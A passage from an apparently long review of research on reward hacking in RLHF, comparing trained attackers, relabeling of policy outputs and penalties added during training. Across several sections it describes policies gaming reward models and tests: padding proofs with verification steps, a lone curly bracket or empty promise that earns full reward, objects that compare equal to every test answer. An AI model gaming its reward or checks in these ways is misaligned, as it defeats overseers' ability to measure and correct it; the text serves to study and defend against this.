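Gemini rated the resulting responses as slightly less harmful than those produced using the original reward model. Readability did not decline, and diversity changed little. However, Pathmanathan and Huang stopped PPO early, so the experiment cannot show whether REFORM delays overoptimization, the main benefit of Adv-RM.

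Some of the improvement may come from removing crude associations. After retraining, the score for a plain explanation of crack cocaine rose from −19.6 to 6.1. But the score for an answer that helped plan a robbery also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so these changes are only suggestive.

Training a reward model to prefer garbled refusals over fluent harmful answers might also encourage a policy to write garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the starting policy rarely writes such text and that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. That protection depends on the penalty, so it would weaken in a long or lightly penalized run. They do not claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust in general. REFORM finds examples of failure without explaining them, and it cannot find every failure.

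### Planting errors in correct solutions

APRM trains a process reward model, which judges single steps of a solution. A set of fixed rules compares each step that the generator rewrites with the original to decide whether it is really wrong. The generator earns:

- +1 if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it;
- 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model catches it;
- −1 if the step is still correct.

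The reward model earns +1 for a correct classification and −1 for an incorrect one.

These payoffs discourage subtle errors unless the generator can reliably make a step wrong. If it makes the step wrong with probability w, and the reward model accepts a wrong step with probability p, its average payoff is wp − (1 − w). Blatant errors that are always wrong and always caught have a payoff of 0. Subtle edits that are wrong half the time, and accepted in 80% of those cases, average 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. At w = 0.9, subtle edits do better than blatant errors only if the reward model accepts more than about 11% of the wrong steps.

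The generator and the reward model both start from Llama-3.1-8B and are trained in turns, five updates at a time. Half of the reward model's training steps are gold steps from the MATH dataset of competition problems, and half are corrupted steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The older corruptions keep the reward model from forgetting how to catch earlier errors. The gold steps keep it from rejecting everything, since it would then be right only half the time and earn an average reward of zero. Juneja and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of this game converges.

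The planted errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, depending on whether that roll is odd or even. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every face. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but took their plain average, 1/4. The correct weighted average is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

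*SPC* (2025) describes an earlier "sneaky generator" that also plants errors. To check each error, a language model repeatedly finishes the solution from both the original step and the altered one. SPC keeps the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This selects errors that the solver does not recover from, while APRM's rules can also count an error that a solver would later correct.

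### Better selection of steps, and some evidence from training

Juneja and colleagues mainly tested APRM as a guide for other models. A solver model writes a solution, sampling each step up to five times, and the reward model judges the samples. They used four solvers and five mathematics benchmarks. The strongest competing reward model was ReST-MCTS, which learns from steps labeled by tree search.

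They report that APRM improved accuracy over ReST-MCTS by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions that differ from the training problems. But the gains calculated from their individual results average 2.3 points, and the largest is on OlympiadBench, not JEEBench. The table shows these calculated gains in percentage points.

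| Benchmark | Guiding four solvers | Training Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (similar to the training data) | −0.9 | +3.8 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 | +7.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| AMC | +1.6 | +2.0 |

When used as guidance, APRM helped only on problems unlike its training data, which is where a static dataset should be weakest. Juneja and colleagues also claim that reward models trained on static data can become harmful as solvers get stronger. They cite a 7.6-point deficit for ReST-MCTS on Gemma-3-27B against Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning. But on that solver ReST-MCTS did better on four of the five benchmarks and trailed by only 0.9 points on the fifth, so no weighted average of the results could produce a 7.6-point deficit.

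The headline gains of 3.4 and 5.3 points come from selection at test time. The solver does not learn from the scores, so it cannot learn to exploit them. The last column of the table is more relevant to overoptimization. It comes from a smaller experiment that trained a policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt.

Even there, two details limit the conclusion. The policy was also rewarded for a correct final answer, so wrong solutions received less reward. And the reward model's probabilities were summed over all steps, so a policy could increase its reward by writing more steps, even if each scored lower. Ten steps at 0.9 earned 9 points, while twenty at 0.6 earned 12. The final accuracies show that training helped, but they don't show whether quality had peaked earlier.

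### Cost compared with a trained attacker

APRM took 72 GPU-hours to train, 12 more than ReST-MCTS, while Adv-RM needed 448 extra hours. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but APRM's generator has a simpler job because it rewrites single steps and keeps learning throughout.

REFORM avoids training an attacker by reinforcement learning, but it needs two language models, one trained on the original labels and one on swapped labels, and five reward scores for every token. At up to 512 tokens per response, the 4,253 pairs added to the Anthropic data required as many as 11 million scores.

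Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to score reasoning steps. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, the adapted version averaged 59.9% across the benchmarks, against 81.8% for APRM. With GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged 76.1% against 83.3%, barely above the 75.3% from a majority vote over five sampled answers. The adapted version was also trained on a different dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how well Adv-RM works on the whole responses it was designed for.

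### Variety of exploits

APRM's generator receives a small bonus for varied output, and its errors did change over time, but some kinds were still missing. The trained reward model accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it applies. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggles to produce such errors. Consistent with this, replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 13-billion-parameter one helped more than enlarging the reward model.

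More variety does not necessarily make for a better repair. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, sorted attacks on the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by type and size of edit and kept the strongest of each kind. The attacks that worked replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and added harmless-looking verification steps. If a solution's k steps have an average score of r and an attacker adds m steps with an average score of u, the overall average rises by

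m / (k + m) · (u − r).

Four added steps at 0.95 raise a four-step solution from 0.70 to 0.825.

Retraining on the sorted collection reduced the number of exploitable problems from 8 out of 54 to between 2 and 4. Retraining on random attacks or on only the strongest attacks left 2 in each case. The largest score increase after retraining on the sorted collection was still 0.18 to 0.21, down from 0.33. All 20 exploits available for retraining used the same padding trick, so the sorted collection was not very varied, and it remains unknown whether a varied set would work better.

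### Resemblance to what a policy would write

REFORM's exploits are probably closer to ordinary text than Adv-RM's repeated prompts and gibberish, because REFORM picks every token from the five most probable. But those probabilities come from a model trained to write bad responses, and a policy that starts from good demonstrations may never write the same responses.

Each of APRM's errors looks realistic on its own, since its rules require the altered step to stay close to the original. But policies can exploit a process reward model in quite different ways. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

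The policy trained against a reward model from Skywork learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning. Its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording its solutions to new problems without changing their mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score. The policy trained against the same Qwen model that Shihab and Afrin attacked learned to write only a single sentence, in which it promised to solve the problem step by step. This sentence received a perfect score, and accuracy fell to zero.

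That sentence contains no error, so producing it would not increase the reward of a generator trained to make steps wrong. The Qwen model was already good at detecting some planted errors, but the policy still exploited it. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched, the model's score fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems, so it could gain little reward by trying to solve them. A stronger policy might behave better. Tiwari and colleagues did not test a reward model trained with APRM. The extra reward that Juneja and colleagues gave for correct final answers would reduce the incentive to write the empty sentence, but it can be used only where a program can check the answer.

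## The case for relabeling the policy's own outputs

The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained found an exploit, a single empty sentence, that a generator of planted errors would be unlikely to write. This suggests that developers could search for exploits more simply by using the policy itself. An exploit damages training only if the policy starts to write it, and once the policy writes it often, it turns up in samples of the policy's outputs. On this view, developers don't need to train a separate attacker, because the policy already finds the exploits that matter. They need to keep labeling the policy's current outputs, which researchers call on-policy data, and retraining the reward model on those labels as the policy changes.

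### Early evidence from games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true reward. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons while the agent trained against it. In many experiments, a program that used the true reward made the comparisons instead.

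In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of spreading them over the whole run. The total stayed the same, at 700 for the robot tasks and 5,500 for most of the games, but the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers explain that the agent's behavior changes during training, so a reward model trained only on early behavior captures only part of the true reward.

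Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when labeling stops. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over the run. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than with continued labeling in any game, even though they had the advantage of a finished reward model from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse because they learned to exploit the reward model.

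With continued labeling, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance but no persistent reward hacking. They picked the clips to label at random, because choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed had worked no better.

Each frozen reward model had already learned from every label in a successful run, but new agents could still exploit three of them. Continued labeling had protected the agent in training but did not make the reward model safe for the next agent. Presumably the labels covered the first agent's behavior during training, and the new agents behaved differently.

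### Repeated updates for language models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied the approach to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained policies against the first model only. The two models gave similar scores early in policy training. Later the second model gave lower scores than the first, a sign that the policies were exploiting the first model. Bai and colleagues attributed this to having too little training data at high scores.

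To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

Researchers tested the benefit of relabeling with two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with identical settings. The reward model for the first policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. The reward model for the second learned from the same number, split equally among those earlier comparisons, comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and comparisons of responses from trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the datasets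 were the same size, the improvement did not come from having more data. The test can't separate the effects of the trained policies' responses and the best-of-n responses, though both add data at high scores.

The newer comparisons were harder to learn. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from trained policies. Better responses differ in subtler ways, so the reward model may learn less from each label in later rounds. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also did not match the reward model's predictions, so some overrating remained.

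Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before training each new version, the developers updated their reward models with comparisons of the latest chat models' responses, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it has seen. To check the results, they also scored the chat models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two scores had not diverged, and the developers suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. They could not confirm this because they did not train a version without updates.

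*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a later and longer production effort, with 15 versions of Meta's conversational models between January 2024 and April 2025 and sustained gains in user engagement. These gains are weak evidence about relabeling itself, because engagement isn't the same as quality and many things can change over 15 versions of a product.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

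In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi measured how overoptimization changes from round to round. They used a small policy (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models (70 million, or 160 million in some runs). A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold labels.

In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the better one. A new reward model, always started from the same checkpoint, was trained on the labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The first of the four rounds was ordinary RLHF on the starting policy's responses. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so a policy at a divergence of 200 lost just 0.02 points, and very little kept it from exploiting the reward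 model.

Wolf and colleagues varied three design choices:

- **Preference data.** The reward model learns from the newest 1,000 pairs, from all pairs so far, or from a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round.
- **Reward function.** The policy trains against the newest reward model, the average or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or a single model made by averaging their weights.
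- **Policy initialization.** Each round begins from the starting policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from a blend of that final policy and the one from which the previous round began.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. The collapse did not recur when every round began from the starting policy. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences, regardless of which preference data the reward model was trained on.

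Keeping all the data gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and its lead was visible by the second round. Combining reward models made less difference. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the minimum did nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the data.

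For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds with every design. Average scores partly hid this overoptimization, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high divergences, most rapidly in the first round.

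### More data or better-placed data

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on the data from every round has 4,000 pairs, four times as many as in the first. Its success could come from training on the policy's recent outputs or from having more examples.

The two methods that hold the dataset at 1,000 pairs help separate these explanations. With only the newest pairs, the fourth reward model learned from as many examples as the first, but the policy trained against it did not collapse. The preference data differed only in which policy had written the responses. This is the one configuration for which Wolf and colleagues ran only four seeds, but the conclusion doesn't rest on those seeds alone, because the method that samples from every round also prevented the collapse.

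Sampling from every round did only slightly better than using the newest pairs, so mixing old and new responses added little by itself. Keeping all the pairs gives the same mixture with four times as much data, and it did clearly better, so Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to the size of the dataset. Fresh responses seem to have prevented the collapse, and more data seems to have raised quality further.

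The experiments did not test whether the additional data had to come from the updated policies. A control for this would train the reward model on 4,000 pairs that all come from the starting policy. If that reward model did as well as the one trained on all the data from four rounds, labeling more of the starting policy's outputs would be enough to match the loop's best results.

Earlier measurements suggest different outcomes for such a control. Gao and colleagues found a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. If that roughly applied here, the first reward model had too little data, and 3,000 more pairs from any source might have helped a great deal. But under the scaling rule of Aouad and colleagues, going from 1,000 pairs to 4,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 10%.

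The older experiments come closer to the missing control, though neither fully provides it. Both Bai and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues kept the number of labels equal and found that fresher data worked better. But Bai and colleagues measured which policy people preferred, not how far quality fell below its peak. In the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the early clips showed agents acting at random, which is much further from competent behavior than a fine-tuned language model's responses are from a trained policy's. Stale labels should therefore do more harm there than they would with language models.

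Fresh pairs can also fail to correct an exploit if both responses contain it. Suppose the reward model gives three extra points to any response that repeats the prompt, and the policy has learned to repeat it every time. Both responses get the three points, which cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the label reflects some other difference. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same policy, so they would have had this problem with any exploit that the policy used in every response. The Llama 2 developers took the two responses from different versions of their model. Adv-RM avoids the problem because the winning response in each of its pairs comes from the starting policy.

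### Resetting the policy

Retraining the reward model does not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's final policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered; its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting from the initial policy each round was the most robust choice.

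They attribute the failure to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. If a damaged policy writes a normal response once in 10,000 attempts, one would appear about once every 39 batches of 256 responses, the batch size Wolf and colleagues used. Even a perfect reward model would rarely have a good response to reward.

Blending each round's final policy with its starting policy was a compromise. The gold score improved on average from round to round, particularly with the larger reward models, but the most badly overoptimized runs did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds, blending could match or overtake a full reset, which discards anything useful the policy has learned.

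Bai and colleagues and the Llama 2 developers also restarted policy training with each new version. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models show that this is risky, because a new policy may find a different weakness. Each restart therefore needs new labels as well as a repaired reward model, unless the new policy happens to develop much as the old one did.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this risk with PBRR, a method that learns a correction and adds it to a flawed reward function. New policies trained on the corrected functions mostly behaved well. Longer training even improved the results in a pandemic policy simulation, but in a blood glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the repair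 used. A developer can therefore rely on the repaired reward function only up to a certain amount of optimization.

### Updating the reward model during policy training

Waiting until the end of a round to update the reward model gives the policy thousands of steps to exploit it. An alternative is to update the reward model while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did.

The laboratory MiniMax trained its M1 reasoning model partly against a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses, and this judge favored long ones. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the developers first tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the model's architecture. These fixes, made in advance, often failed to stop the policy from exploiting length during reinforcement learning. The developers then monitored whether responses were growing longer without solving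 more tasks, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as they detected this.

MiniMax's account directly supports watching the policy, since adversarial examples prepared in advance had not been enough. But MiniMax also clipped and reshaped the rewards, and it published no measurements that isolate the effect of recalibration. It also didn't explain how it made the adversarial examples, so their failure doesn't show that examples from a trained attacker such as Adv-RM's would also be insufficient.

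A small experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a frozen reward model with an updated one. The reward model uses eight features of each response to distinguish human-written responses from the policy's, so it can learn from the policy's latest outputs without new labels. A policy of 3 billion parameters exploited the frozen reward model through the length of its responses, and refitting the reward model during training suppressed this. Whether refitting also improved quality depended on which features the reward model used.

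Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated a reward model at every step of policy training on mathematics problems. Their reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and estimates whether the response is correct. At each step the policy writes 16 responses per question, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. VerifyRM then learns from new pairs, constructed as follows:

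1. A rule-based program called Math-Verify compares the final answers with the reference, and Cooper picks one of the policy's responses that the program accepts. This is the winning response.
2. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. This is the losing response.
3. Math-Verify checks the rewritten response, and the assistant tries again if the program accepts it.
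4. If no valid pair results, Cooper skips the question in that update.

The losing responses are therefore altered copies of the policy's correct work, not exploits that the policy found. If the policy writes a wrong answer that VerifyRM overrates, that answer never enters the training data. Cooper relabels only the policy's successes, so it is a partial test of the view that labels on the policy's own outputs suffice.

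Cooper probably uses this design because Math-Verify is more reliable when it accepts a response than when it rejects one. On a benchmark of labeled responses, 345 of the 360 that it accepted were correct, or 96%. But 204 of the 738 that it rejected were also correct, mostly because it could not read the answer's format. If Cooper had used rejected responses as the losing half of each pair, more than a quarter of those labels might have been wrong. Rewriting a correct response to create the losing one makes it much more likely that the losing one is wrong.

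Around step 120, the accuracy of the policy trained against a frozen VerifyRM dropped from 58% to below 52% on MATH500, while its reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks at the end of training, in percent.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
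| None (starting policy) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 for the frozen model with Qwen, which does not match their individual scores and understates the collapse.

VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark of labeled responses stayed near 89.7% during Cooper's training, close to the frozen model's 89.4%. This test on ordinary responses could not distinguish the frozen model, which led to collapse, from the updated one, which did not.

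It is less clear how Cooper prevents the collapse without ever labeling an exploit. It may work because the two responses in each pair share a style and differ mainly in correctness. If the policy adopts a phrase that VerifyRM overrates, the phrase will appear in some correct responses and remain when those responses are rewritten to be incorrect. Because the phrase is then in both the winning and the losing response, VerifyRM learns to rely on other evidence. This would stop working once an exploit had entirely replaced real solutions, because there would be no correct responses to rewrite.

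Data quantity is a confound here too. With 10,000 questions and ten passes through them, Cooper could add up to 100,000 pairs to the 58,700 examples on which VerifyRM first trained. Hong and colleagues did not test a reward model that was trained on an equal number of rewritten pairs from the starting policy's responses and then frozen. Cooper also beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point, so a developer who can check answers with a program gains little by adding the reward model. Cooper needs such a program to choose its winning responses, so it can't be used as it stands for open-ended writing, where reward models are most useful.

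### The reply from the attacker's side

Supporters of using a trained attacker can answer that a policy's ordinary outputs rarely expose a reward model's worst errors. As evidence, they can cite Bukharin and colleagues, whose over-trained policies seldom succeeded as attackers. Labeling ordinary outputs mostly corrects small misjudgments and leaves the severe errors in place.

Relabeling is also slow to catch rare exploits. Ibarz and colleagues note that annotators can correct a loophole once it features significantly in the agent's behavior. If a policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses, a round of 2,000 labeled responses, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, has only an 18% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning can then make the exploit common before the next round of labeling, and the policy may need a reset. A reset wastes little compute with 410 million parameters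 but a lot in a large training run. The developer avoids that waste if an attacker finds the exploit beforehand.

Defenders of relabeling can reply that a rare exploit does little harm until it becomes common in the policy's outputs, and by then it is easy to find. Many of the severe errors that an attacker uncovers may never become common. This reply is strongest when developers can inspect the policy often and return to an earlier version. It is weaker if the policy will face new prompts after training, because a rare failure could become common on those prompts, with no further training round to correct it.

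*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers used both methods against exploits in training environments, rather than in a learned reward model. They first had agents try to cheat in the environments and repaired the weaknesses the agents found. During training they kept auditing the policy's own behavior, because it might find shortcuts that the first search had missed. They gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero, and its share stayed below 2% throughout, though this figure leaves out any cheating the audits missed.

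No study has directly compared the two methods on reward models. Bukharin and colleagues did not include repeated relabeling among their baselines, and Wolf and colleagues did not include an attacker. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same reward model, add the same number of labeled pairs in each round, and train new policies of the same kind against the resulting reward models.

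## The case that the policy finds new exploits after retraining

Training an attacker and relabeling repeatedly both produce a retrained reward model, which the next policy trains against. According to the third view, retraining fixes the exploits developers have found, and the policy then finds others. Developers should therefore watch for exploits while the policy trains and stop rewarding them immediately.

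### A retraining test that failed

The most direct evidence comes from Baldo and colleagues, mostly at the health company Sword Health. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to read a conversation with a patient and write the clinical counselor's next reply. The reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. During the policy's training, a separate language model kept a list of bad behaviors that the reward model seemed to score highly, such as asking several questions at once or lecturing the patient about how a technique works.

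They then used the list to repair the reward model, building new training pairs from responses to the same prompt. The winning response showed none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, and the losing response showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to roughly 30,000 original ones. The new reward model's accuracy on test preferences was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy was trained against the new model, its score on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counseling conversations, again rose and then fell while its score from the reward model kept rising.

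Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model even after developers correct specific biases. The test shows that this repair failed, but not that new exploits were the reason. The old habits may still have earned extra reward, and the researchers did not report how the new reward model scored them. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs is weak evidence of whether they did, since the listed habits may determine the preferred response in only a few of those pairs.

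The repair also looks weak because of how the pairs were chosen. Pairs that the original reward model already ranked correctly teach it little, and Baldo and colleagues did not exclude them. If the habits had no effect on the score and the winners were spread evenly over the top quarter of responses, a winner would outscore a randomly chosen loser 87.5% of the time. The true share of correctly ranked pairs should be lower, because the reward model favors the habits. Adv-RM's pairs, by contrast, are meant to be ones that the reward model gets wrong.

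In a further run with the new reward model, the language model listed 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists. Judging by the descriptions, about half of the 15 closely resemble earlier ones, including restating the patient's words before a question and offering a set of answers to choose from. These habits seem to have persisted after retraining. Two lists can also differ when the reward model is the same, because a language model words each entry freely. A run with longer conversations against the original reward model produced 13 habits that only partly matched the original 20.

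One new habit, writing replies that are too short, looks like a real shift, since many habits on the original list make replies longer. An example is a bare "Night." at the end of a conversation. Retraining may have created this exploit by leading the reward model to overrate short replies, because the wordier reply often lost in the thousands of pairs used for retraining.

Preference pairs are also poorly suited to correcting some of these habits. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless once, but under the original reward model the policy came to open about 60% of its replies that way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't measure how often the policy uses a phrase, so the pairs could discourage the habit only by training the reward model to penalize the phrase every time it appears.

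### What happens when other exploits remain

Three experiments show more clearly that policies switch exploits, although none involved retraining a reward model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Judges of this kind accept some worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

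For each worthless pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per training step. For example, if 4% of the policy's 256 responses per step follow the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 6. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure.

They then repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different one and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

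The time until the policy exploited a pattern was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. Blocking a pattern with an exposure of 6 therefore roughly doubles the time if the next pattern has an exposure of 3, but adds little if the next has 5. In the 300-step main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, which suggests that a developer needs to block only a limited number of patterns for a run of a given length. But in some later runs, patterns with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46 took over after another exploit had spread, so 1.92 isn't a firm threshold.

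The policy also had unusually many alternative exploits available. The original policy almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted all of them in its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, saw similar switching in programming tasks. They deliberately put three weaknesses in the tests. One weakness let through any object defined to compare as equal to every expected answer. When about 40% of the policy's solutions were exploits, the researchers closed two of the weaknesses and continued training. Sixty steps later, 49% to 61% of all solutions used the remaining weakness, depending on which one was left open, and these solutions made up 85% to 91% of all exploits.

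They also switched a copy of the policy to accurate tests for 80 steps, which reduced the share of exploits to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, the share returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. A policy that has learned to exploit one scorer may therefore relearn the behavior quickly if a later scorer has the same weakness. This is another reason to reset the policy after a repair.

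Both experiments show that a policy uses whatever exploit remains open. But the researchers supplied the alternative exploits, so the experiments don't show that a reward model always has another one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides a counterexample, in which new policies mostly behaved well on the repaired reward functions.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a policy runs out of exploits. Their policy proposed strategies for scoring points under simulated versions of real regulations, such as those on drug patents. After each iteration, a new written rule banned every loophole that had worked, and strategies that broke a rule earned nothing. Over 100 iterations in five of these simulations, the best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end.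 Many later strategies relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones and complied only with the wording of the new rules.

This setup encouraged evasion more than ordinary policy training does, because the policy could read the rules and earned extra reward for beating the previous best score. The bans acted during training, so the result also counts against defenses of that kind. A ban on the visible form of an exploit can fail in the same way as a retrained reward model.

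### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score. It works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, because those are the ones that training reinforces.
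2. It describes a habit as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. The habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second pass discards rules that an existing penalty already covers. Each search adds at most one penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against all active penalties.
4. A penalty is retired when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

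The training reward is

r(x, y) − λ · (number of penalties that y triggers), with λ = 0.5.

A reply that scores 1.5 but triggers three penalties ends up with 0, so it ranks below a plain reply that scores 0.8. The search runs in the background during policy training.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counseling and short stories, training for 200 steps on each. The table shows benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

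| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counseling (1 to 6) | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0 to 100) | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

Quality still declined after its peak, but by about 60% less than without penalties. The peak was also higher on both tasks, whereas Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline. With the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

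About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas. Dynalize's penalties target unnatural and formulaic replies, so the overall score may overstate how much the counseling improved. The other four criteria improved too, by 0.19 to 0.35 points. GLM 5.2 also played the patients and judged the conversations, so its scores might have favored a policy trained on its own penalties. Two other language models rated the same conversations and found gains at least as large.

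A penalty can act only after the habit it targets has appeared. Under Dynalize, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it had without penalties, until a penalty covered that opening. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises this objection to grading criteria that change during training. It instead simulates how a policy would exploit the criteria and repairs them before training starts, much as Adv-RM does for reward models.

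Waiting too long to add a penalty can also make it useless. Dynalize compares each response with the average of 16 responses to the same prompt. If all 16 show the habit, they all lose half a point, the average falls by the same amount and the penalty has no effect. This almost never happens when 60% of responses show the habit. At 99%, it would happen for about 85% of prompts if the responses were independent (0.99^16 = 0.85).

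New penalties kept appearing during the counseling run, with 11 in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100. These counts overstate the number of new exploits, because at least four of the 20 penalties concern explaining the science or the rationale behind a suggestion, despite the check for duplicates. One long explanation could trigger several of them and lose half a point for each.

Other methods also adapt during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, updates its grading criteria as the policy explores new behavior. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model itself at each training step, using the policy's latest responses. *CARE* (2026) describes periodic retraining on fresh human feedback as the standard remedy in RLHF but calls it costly and slow. Dynalize avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, but it needs a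 judge to read every response.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method from Beigi and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, an attacker called the hacker searches for exploits in a frozen reward model while a classifier called the auditor learns to recognize them. In the second, an ordinary policy trains, and the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses.

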